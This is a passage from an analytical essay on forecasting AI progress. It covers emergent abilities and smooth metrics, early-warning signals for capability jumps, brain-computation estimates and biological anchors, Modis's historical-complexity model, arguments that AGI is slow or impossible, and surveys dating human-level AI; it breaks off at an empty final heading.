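Researchers devised the smooth measures after they had seen the jumps, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. It is easier to find a measure that turns a known jump into a smooth curve than to choose one beforehand and extend its curve to a model that nobody has trained yet. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that jumps on one measure and grows gradually on another should still count as emergent. The answer depends partly on how "emergent" is defined, and either way a forecaster would still need to know whether the smooth measure gives any warning of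 the jump.

### Do any jumps survive a smooth measure?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but there is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested partly trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Lower Brier scores are better. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75, while a model that gives 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the others scores 0.48. Both measures change gradually if the model's probabilities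 do, yet both improved sharply once the model's loss fell below a threshold.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute many jumps in ability to chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot see how much the seed affects the results. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the seed. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a method that still worked on longer numbers.

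At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned such a method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

This can mislead. Suppose each model either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%, and the chance of success is 20% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 80% for large ones. The average score rises steadily with size, from 18% to 45% to 72%. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size. There is also a 20% chance that a model will score lower than a smaller one.

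The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a smooth measure, the loss on the token that each model predicted worst. They also found one abrupt change across the whole population when they varied the number of layers, the successive stages through which a model processes its input. The first highly successful models appeared at three layers, before success became the most common result. A model therefore needs a minimum size to learn the method, but a single series of models can seem to improve suddenly at a size well above that minimum.

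Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the parameters in part of the upper layers with random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25%, the rate for guessing, or somewhat more. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

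The loss on MMLU also showed two groups in the smaller model, so the scoring method did not create the split. However, the split mostly separated models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that had not, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Retraining part of a finished model also may not produce the same variation as training one from scratch.

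### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence it had seen once before. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

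Within a single training run, the model's probability for the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with a change in some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the token the model had to copy.

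Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the new patterns caused the jump. They took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy before it. This recovered most of the ability. They had chosen those heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result does not show that the patterns explain the ability in general. But it is good evidence that the model itself had changed, and that the jump did not come only from how its answers were scored.

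Another of their experiments suggests why progress can be invisible for so long. They trained a small model to predict 16 digits, each a 0 or a 1. Each digit depended on whether the number of 1s in three particular places among 16 earlier digits was odd or even. Any two of the three places give no information about the answer, so a model that has found only two still does no better than guessing. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right places for one of the digits. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right places, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

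### Can the size of a jump be predicted?

If a smooth measure rises before a test score jumps, a forecaster can extend its trend and convert the result into a predicted score, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a 20-token answer that must be entirely correct, an accuracy of 95% per token gives a score of 36%, while a forecast range of 93% to 97% per token gives scores from 23% to 54%.

The smooth measure, loss, also gets harder to predict the further researchers extrapolate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even in models with 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of one with 268 million. When they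 extended such laws much further, however, estimates that agreed near the data diverged widely, mainly because small models provide little information about the lowest loss that any model could reach.

Suppose one model has a loss of 4.0 and another, with ten times the computing power, has a loss of 3.5. Two laws can fit both results exactly and still give very different forecasts.

| | Law with a minimum loss of 1.5 | Law with a minimum loss of 2.5 |
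|---|---|---|
| Fall in the distance from the minimum, per tenfold increase | one fifth | one third |
| Forecast for 10 times the larger model's computing power | 3.10 | 3.17 |
| Forecast for 100,000 times | 2.16 | 2.63 |

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict what the model can do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance improved reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks.

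Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a measure closer to the task. They show a model an expert's solution and record, at each token, how well the model predicts what the expert wrote next. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict important steps in the solution well, so the measure can show progress while the test score is still zero. The experts in their main experiment were other AI models. Across 18 models and six difficult reasoning tests, a combination of these measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text.

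They also used the early training of one model with 7 billion parameters to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computing power.

The errors behind this average varied a lot from test to test. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call its results comparable on the other five, but on one of these, OpenBookQA, it was wrong by 6.9 points while the forecast from computing power was almost exactly right. They did not test whether the method can predict scores on hard reasoning tests in the same way, or scores for a larger model than the one they measured. The method can probably improve forecasts of gradual progress, but it has not yet predicted the size of a jump in a new generation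 of models.

People have also tried to forecast test scores without such methods. CSET describes forecasting competitions that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run for several years. In 2021, researchers greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022. Their forecasts for the following year were much more accurate.

### Can its timing be predicted?

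Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when induction would appear during training. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, after reading the name "Anna Kowalska" once, a model with this ability predicts "Kowalska" when "Anna" appears again. To do this, the model has to find the token that followed "Anna" the first time. Before learning induction, a model usually develops an attention head that attends to the previous token, and Howe used this head as an early sign of induction.

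Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the early warning came a median of 975 steps before it. The warning appeared across the models in almost the same order as induction did (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its warning came a median of only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

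Howe then turned the warning into a forecast with a range of 300 steps. The forecast was correct for all 15 models set aside to test it. Without adjustment, it was also correct for all 10 models with a different design and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could never acquire induction, either because it didn't help predict their training text or because they had only one layer. The early warning produced no false alarms in the original language. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it went off in all ten of these models. Howe had predicted this weakness, and fixed it by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output. With the appropriate rule for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 models, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as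 high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level.

The 975-step delay did not hold in every experiment. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. A proportional rule worked better, because the warning came about 84% of the way to the jump in all the experiments. Under this rule, a warning at step 5,000 means the jump should come at around step 5,950, and probably between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was correct for all five models in a new test.

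These tests are unusually strict for this field, but they cover one ability in tiny models, and nobody independent supervised them. The times also varied little. A guess of 6,525 steps for every one of the first 30 models would have been wrong by at most 875. The warning also comes only after training has begun, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop and run more tests, but a forecaster could not use it to predict the year in which somebody will build a model with the ability.

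Predicting that year would require knowing how large a model has to be, and Zhao's results suggest the answer should be a probability for each size. Zhao and colleagues also cite Charlie Snell and colleagues, who found that an ability can appear in smaller models if researchers train them specifically on the task. Such training could give early notice that an ability is within reach, but only for tasks that someone has thought of.

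### Can anyone list the abilities in advance?

All of these methods start with an ability that researchers have already named. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, includes dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues proposed these as candidates for future jumps. But their list contains only tasks for which somebody has written a test.

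Ganguli and colleagues argue that some abilities remain unknown until a user happens to ask for them, because people can give a language model almost any input. A new way of prompting can also reveal an ability in an existing model. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. Wei and colleagues report that this technique beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, so researchers who had tried it only on smaller models might have dismissed it.

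Some abilities are also hard to test even after someone has listed them. CSET cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of people, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. Researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of this kind. It is unclear what smooth measure could have predicted the result for a larger model.

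This problem is smaller for forecasts of human-level AI than for forecasts of new dangers. Forecasters of human-level AI can start from a list of human abilities, though researchers disagree about how to divide it up, while no comparable list exists for abilities that people lack.

### From small models to frontier ones

Most of the experiments on jumps used models much smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The largest Pythia model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Researchers can measure the role of chance only by training the same model many times, and Howe notes that frontier developers have just one run.

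For any one ability, chance probably matters less as models grow. The larger Qwen model reliably relearned the multiple-choice format from a mixture on which the smaller one often failed. But a frontier model might still succeed or fail by chance at abilities barely within its reach, as small models do with easier ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that two models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer who knew the loss at which an ability appears could use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power a model needs to reach that loss. This method fails when the data change, and developers often change their data between generations of models. Frontier models also go through further training after they have learned to predict text,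 and the experiments on jumps in ability did not cover this stage.

Averages over many abilities are easier to forecast than single abilities, just as the pressure of a gas is easier to predict than the speed of one molecule. If 1,000 abilities each appeared independently at a random time within ten years, nobody could predict when a particular one would appear, but usually between 90 and 110 would appear each year. This may be one reason why indices that combine many benchmarks show smoother trends than individual tests do. The smoothing would fail if a single advance produced many abilities at once.

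Forecasters can use a smooth trend in average performance to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they define it by average performance. If the definition requires all of ten abilities, the date depends on whichever appears last. If each ability has a 90% chance of appearing by a certain year, and the ten are independent, the chance that all of them will have appeared by then is only 35%.

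## Can human-level AI be dated from the complexity of the brain or of history?

Forecasters who cannot measure the complexity of cognition can try to measure something related to it. Some estimate how much computing the human brain does and when AI systems will do as much. Others look for a trend in the complexity of human history. Several critics also start from the brain's complexity but conclude that human-level AI is far off or impossible.

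### How much computing does a brain do?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain does. The estimate is in FLOP/s, the number of basic calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs each second. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

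The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by adding up the brain's activity. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reproduce them all. Half of this range, on a logarithmic scale, comes from not knowing how much of a synapse's chemistry matters for thinking.

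The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with about 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second if both do the same amount of computing per gram.

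The limit method uses physics to set a maximum on the computing power needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough.

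The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts, but Carlsmith did not settle on a figure from it. Overall, he thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The methods' results differ by orders of magnitude because they estimate different things. The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to imitate the brain's signals, the functional method estimates the computing needed to do the brain's work in another way, and the limit method only rules out very high values. Carlsmith also distinguishes between the computing that the best possible program would need and the computing needed by a program that people could find. The second can be much larger. For example, adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000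 in sequence takes almost a million additions, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only three operations.

Matching the brain's computing power has not been enough to produce human-level AI. The Roadrunner supercomputer in New Mexico reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and since 2022 a single Nvidia H100 chip has roughly matched that rate in low-precision calculations. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers have had the hardware to run a human-level system for years but have lacked the software.

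### From the brain's computing power to a date

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This is a different threshold from human-level AI, although the two may arrive close together. Her "biological anchors" are estimates, derived from biology, of how much computation such training might require.

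The lifetime anchor treats childhood and early adulthood as training. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all nervous systems since they first evolved. If together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a billion years, the total is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors between these extremes, which combine a brain-sized AI model with scaling laws for how much data such a model needs. Suppose the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁵ examples. Training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁶ if each is a task that lasts a day, or about 10⁵ seconds. The length of the examples changes the requirement by a factor of 100,000, which is more than the range of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate.

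To get a date, Cotra projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing required. Her median forecast was around 2050.

In 2022, Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This was more than the unadjusted lifetime anchor, but PaLM was not human-level AI. That is only weak evidence against Cotra's forecast, which had adjusted the anchor upwards and given it a weight of only 5%.

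Her assumption about algorithms looks too cautious. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement about 5-fold, compared with 512-fold for every eight months. However, progress in predicting text may not carry over fully to the long tasks that dominated her estimates.

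In 2022, Cotra moved her median a decade earlier, to around 2040, partly because she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. She did not need a new estimate of the brain's computing power to make this change, and that estimate was never the main source of uncertainty. Neither median date has arrived, so it is too early to judge the forecasts.

### Measures of brain complexity and consciousness

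Neuroscientists also measure the complexity of brain activity directly, but for another purpose. To find the perturbational complexity index (PCI), they send a magnetic pulse through the skull, record the brain's electrical response and convert the recording into 0s and 1s. They then apply Lempel-Ziv compression:

PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the compression finds, L is the length of the recording in digits, and H is the entropy of its mix of 0s and 1s. The index is low if the brain barely responds or if all its regions respond in the same way, and higher if many regions respond in different ways.

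In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a PCI cut-off of 0.31 correctly separated conscious states, including dreaming, from unconscious ones, including deep sleep and anaesthesia, in 150 people. With the same cut-off, they identified 36 of 38 patients whose behaviour showed minimal signs of consciousness. This is strong validation by the standards of complexity measures, but researchers validated the index against consciousness, not test scores. PCI can fall without any loss of ability, as it does when a chess grandmaster is in dreamless sleep.

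The index grew out of integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness. The theory's quantity Φ measures how far the causal structure of a whole system exceeds that of its separate parts. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so the evidence for the theory is indirect. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted this. Φ also depends on a machine's physical wiring, so two computers that give identical answers to every question can have different values of Φ. Even if the theory is right about consciousness, a forecaster could not use Φ to measure ability.

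### Measuring the complexity of history

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for a trend in human history instead. He assumes that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, or if more time passes before the next one. Importance is therefore complexity multiplied by duration. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that each one adds is

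ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔT is the number of years until the next milestone and I is a constant. Modis's figures set I to 1, so a milestone followed by 50 quiet years adds 1/50, or 0.02.

He compiled 128 events since the domestication of fire. They came from Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, a list by a Nobel laureate, a list he had made with a colleague, 25 events from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and a few suggestions from other scientists. He grouped them into 14 milestones and dated each by the weighted average of its events' dates. The table shows the six most recent milestones.

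| Milestone | Average date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, experimental science | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| The Internet, the human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | unknown | 0.035 (forecast) |

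Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 values, plotted against milestone number rather than year. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI. He reads AI's complexity from the curve as 0.035, which gives a wait of 1/0.035, or about 29 years, so he expects the next milestone in about 2052. A second fit, using only events that appear at least twice in his data, gives 2050. Later milestones come at longer and longer intervals as complexity declines.

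The fit is close, but it depends heavily on which events are counted. If a historian counted the personal computer as a separate milestone in 1977, the 44-year gap after 1951 would split into 26 and 18 years. The 1951 and 1977 milestones would then have values of 0.038 and 0.056, the value would fall to 0.036 with the Internet, and the peak would come almost two decades earlier. If the historian left out the Internet instead, the value of the 1951 milestone would drop from 0.023 to 0.014, and complexity would have started to decline in the middle of the twentieth century. Modis calculates statistical errors from the spread of dates within each group, but he does not estimate the error from the choice of events.

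The assumption of equal importance matters just as much. With the same curve, the next milestone comes in 2080 if AI is twice as important as the others, and in 2037 if it is half as important. Modis has no independent measure of importance or complexity, so the assumption cannot be tested against his data. The assumption also makes his "complexity" the inverse of a number of years, although he defines it as the capacity to incorporate information.

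The crowding of recent milestones may also be an effect of memory. Counting back from 2000, the milestones from printing to the transistor lie 542, 231, 104 and 49 years in the past, so each is a little less than half as far back as the one before. A list would have this pattern if people remembered fewer events the further back they looked. Modis raises this objection himself and replies that the forecast depends mostly on the last six milestones, and that society is unlikely to have forgotten anything of the greatest importance since the Renaissance. His reply is reasonable, but people can also overrate recent events, and the position of the peak depends on the most recent ones.

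He does try to relate complexity to world population growth, which also follows a bell-shaped curve and peaked about 25 years before complexity did. He suggests that young people need about that long before they add complexity to society. However, the peaks of any two single-peaked curves will line up if the researcher can choose the delay afterwards.

The method cannot give a value for AI's complexity until the next milestone arrives. If that happened in 2030, the value would be 1/7, or about 0.14, four times the Internet's, and the claim that complexity has peaked would be wrong. But it is unclear whether human-level AI would count as a new milestone or as part of the 2023 one. In 2022, Modis expected AI by 2033. He now treats 2023 as the date it arrived and compares this with Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which was for human-level AI. Modis's forecast for around 2050 does not specify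 what will happen then, so it is not a forecast of human-level AI.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, also predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would improve themselves so fast that nobody could foresee the results. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that such machines need better software as well as faster hardware, and that nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and complicated theories to make further progress.

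AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reports that Allen and Greaves thought developers were unlikely to obtain the software by 2045, whether by understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts objects that the two gave no comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were advancing or how far each had to go, so the slow progress they described cannot be used to estimate a date.

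There is some evidence for such a brake. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips continued to improve exponentially over that period, because companies kept hiring more researchers. A complexity brake can therefore make progress more expensive without slowing it down.

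Kurzweil replies, in a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. Specifying each of the brain's 100 trillion connections separately would take about 450 trillion bytes, since picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, and Kurzweil estimates that it contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. He concludes that the brain's structure must be highly repetitive.

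This is a good argument that the design has low Kolmogorov complexity, apart from what a person learns. It does not show that the design is easy to find or understand. Rule 30, for example, is very short but produces a pattern that looks mostly like noise. The genome's length also leaves out part of what is needed to build a brain, because the genome works only inside a living cell, which reads and carries out its instructions.

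Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objects more directly that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. This has proved difficult even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour from it. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they connect or how each one responds. Copying a brain therefore still requires understanding its parts, though perhaps not how they produce thought.

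### Can a mind understand its own complexity?

In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) suggests a limit that more research might never overcome. Gros's working hypothesis is that higher intelligence requires a more complex brain or program. The complexity a mind can understand might then always fall short of the complexity of the system that produces it. A mouse would be too simple to understand a mouse brain, a human too simple to understand a human brain, and a superhuman AI too simple to understand itself. Gros calls this the complexity conundrum and describes it as a rather philosophical speculation.

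No theorem of logic establishes such a limit. A computer program can contain a complete description of itself, and programmers regularly write short programs that print their own code. Understanding requires more than a description, but people can also share the work. A company of engineers can design an airliner even though no single engineer understands every part of it. The worm also counts against the suggestion that the conundrum explains the slow progress of neuroscience. A human brain is far more complex than the worm's 302 neurons, so if the suggestion were right, people should have little difficulty understanding the worm.

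Even if the conundrum is real, Gros does not think it would prevent human-level AI. People could still build it by reverse engineering the brain or by trial and error, for instance with programs that imitate evolution. But he thinks the conundrum would rule out a singularity, because no generation of machines would understand itself well enough to design the next. If people can succeed by trial and error, however, it is unclear why machines could not do the same.

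### Can nobody model a complex system well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the strongest claim. According to Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, however fast computers become. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human.
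2. The only way to build such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

They conclude that AGI will never exist and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They also argue that no machine will match the general intelligence of a crow.

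Landgrebe and Smith's fourth premise relies partly on two properties of complex systems. Such a system is non-Markovian, meaning that its next state depends on more than its last few states. A friend's reply today may depend on something you said last year. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that averages lose essential information about how it behaves. Suppose a coin toss multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across many players rises by 5% per toss, but a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% with every two tosses, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. They argue that no sample of past conversations can represent future ones, so nobody can train a program to converse as people do.

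In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody can build such models with current mathematics. Rapaport finds nothing in the book comparable to Turing's proof that no general method can determine which programs will stop. Landgrebe and Smith rely instead on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary advance will not come. Rapaport also notes that they define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model predictively. This makes the fourth premise nearly true by definition, and they have to show that the relevant parts of human cognition really are complex in this sense. A textbook they draw on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

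He also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. People drive, talk and make plans with incomplete knowledge of the world, and a self-driving car only has to be as safe as a human driver. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that even an approximate model fails, because its errors grow exponentially. Weather models show why this need not matter. If a model's error doubles every two days, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in 20 days. The model can no longer predict the weather on a particular date, but it still produces realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, an AI system would only have to respond as sensibly as people do, not predict what a particular person will say next. Computational irreducibility would not rule this out either, since a computer can run a process step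 by step even if no shortcut exists.

### What training changes

Allen and Greaves assume that developers must understand an ability before they can build it, and Landgrebe and Smith assume that someone must model the brain. Training can avoid both requirements. A developer chooses a network design, a collection of data and a way to score the output, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Nobody has to know how the finished network will work. For example, nobody programmed the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found in the Pythia models. Evolution is an even stronger precedent, because it produced human brains without anyone understanding how they work.

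Landgrebe and Smith would not accept that this avoids their objection. They regard a trained network as another mathematical model fitted to samples, and they think samples from a complex system can never be adequate. They accept that DeepMind's Go program developed strategies absent from its examples, but attribute this to the fixed rules of the game. In the 2025 edition, they keep the same core argument and apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT. The disagreement is therefore about how well, if at all, a system trained on limited data can cope with situations that differ from that data. Researchers can test this, unlike a claim about all possible mathematics.

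The table shows how AI progress up to late 2026 bears on the main premises.

| Premise | Source | Effect of later AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must understand cognition before they can build it | Allen and Greaves | False for many separate abilities, open for all of them together |
| Understanding the brain gets harder as science advances | Allen and Greaves | Untouched |
| A mind cannot fully understand its own architecture | Gros | Untouched |
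| Only an emulation of the brain could be generally intelligent | Landgrebe and Smith | Weaker, but not refuted |
| Nobody can train a program to converse as people do | Landgrebe and Smith | Much weaker |
| Nobody can build a predictive model of the whole brain | Landgrebe and Smith | Untouched |

The second premise in the table may well be true, but it matters less to forecasters if developers can make progress without understanding the brain. The claim about conversation has held up worst, because language models now hold long conversations on subjects their developers never anticipated. The models still make mistakes, but people misunderstand each other too, so the mistakes support Landgrebe and Smith's claim of a limit only if they are worse than human ones or of a kind that more training does not reduce.

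Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045. Training may not produce abilities that are hard to score, such as choosing a good research question. If those abilities require a theory of cognition, the complexity brake could delay human-level AI even though it did not delay chatbots. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is harder to test. A system that matched people at everything would refute it, but failure to build one by any particular date would not confirm it, because developers might succeed later.

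## How far do unsettled measures move the forecast dates?

Recent forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. Surveys and forecasting platforms use different milestones, so part of this range comes from the questions and part from real disagreement about AI progress.

### What do the forecasts predict?

Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. An early version of the first, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things that are "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The system must pass a Turing test, work out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the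 video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

The second question has harder criteria, which *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. The tasks only have to be "completable by at least some humans". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask deliberately difficult questions. It must also assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

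The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Survey participants forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

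AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents estimate when that will happen, and others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the results of the latest survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024.

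The table shows the date by which each group puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 50%. The ranges run from the 25% date to the 75% date.

| Group | Forecast made | Milestone | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
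| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | not given |

The experts' date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic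 than they are.

The date for AI Impacts' every-task milestone is eight years earlier than the institute's date, although the milestone seems harder because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute, however, requires the system to be on sale and most of the panel to agree that it qualifies. The two groups of respondents also differ, so comparing their dates cannot show how much the definitions matter.

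### How much does the wording matter?

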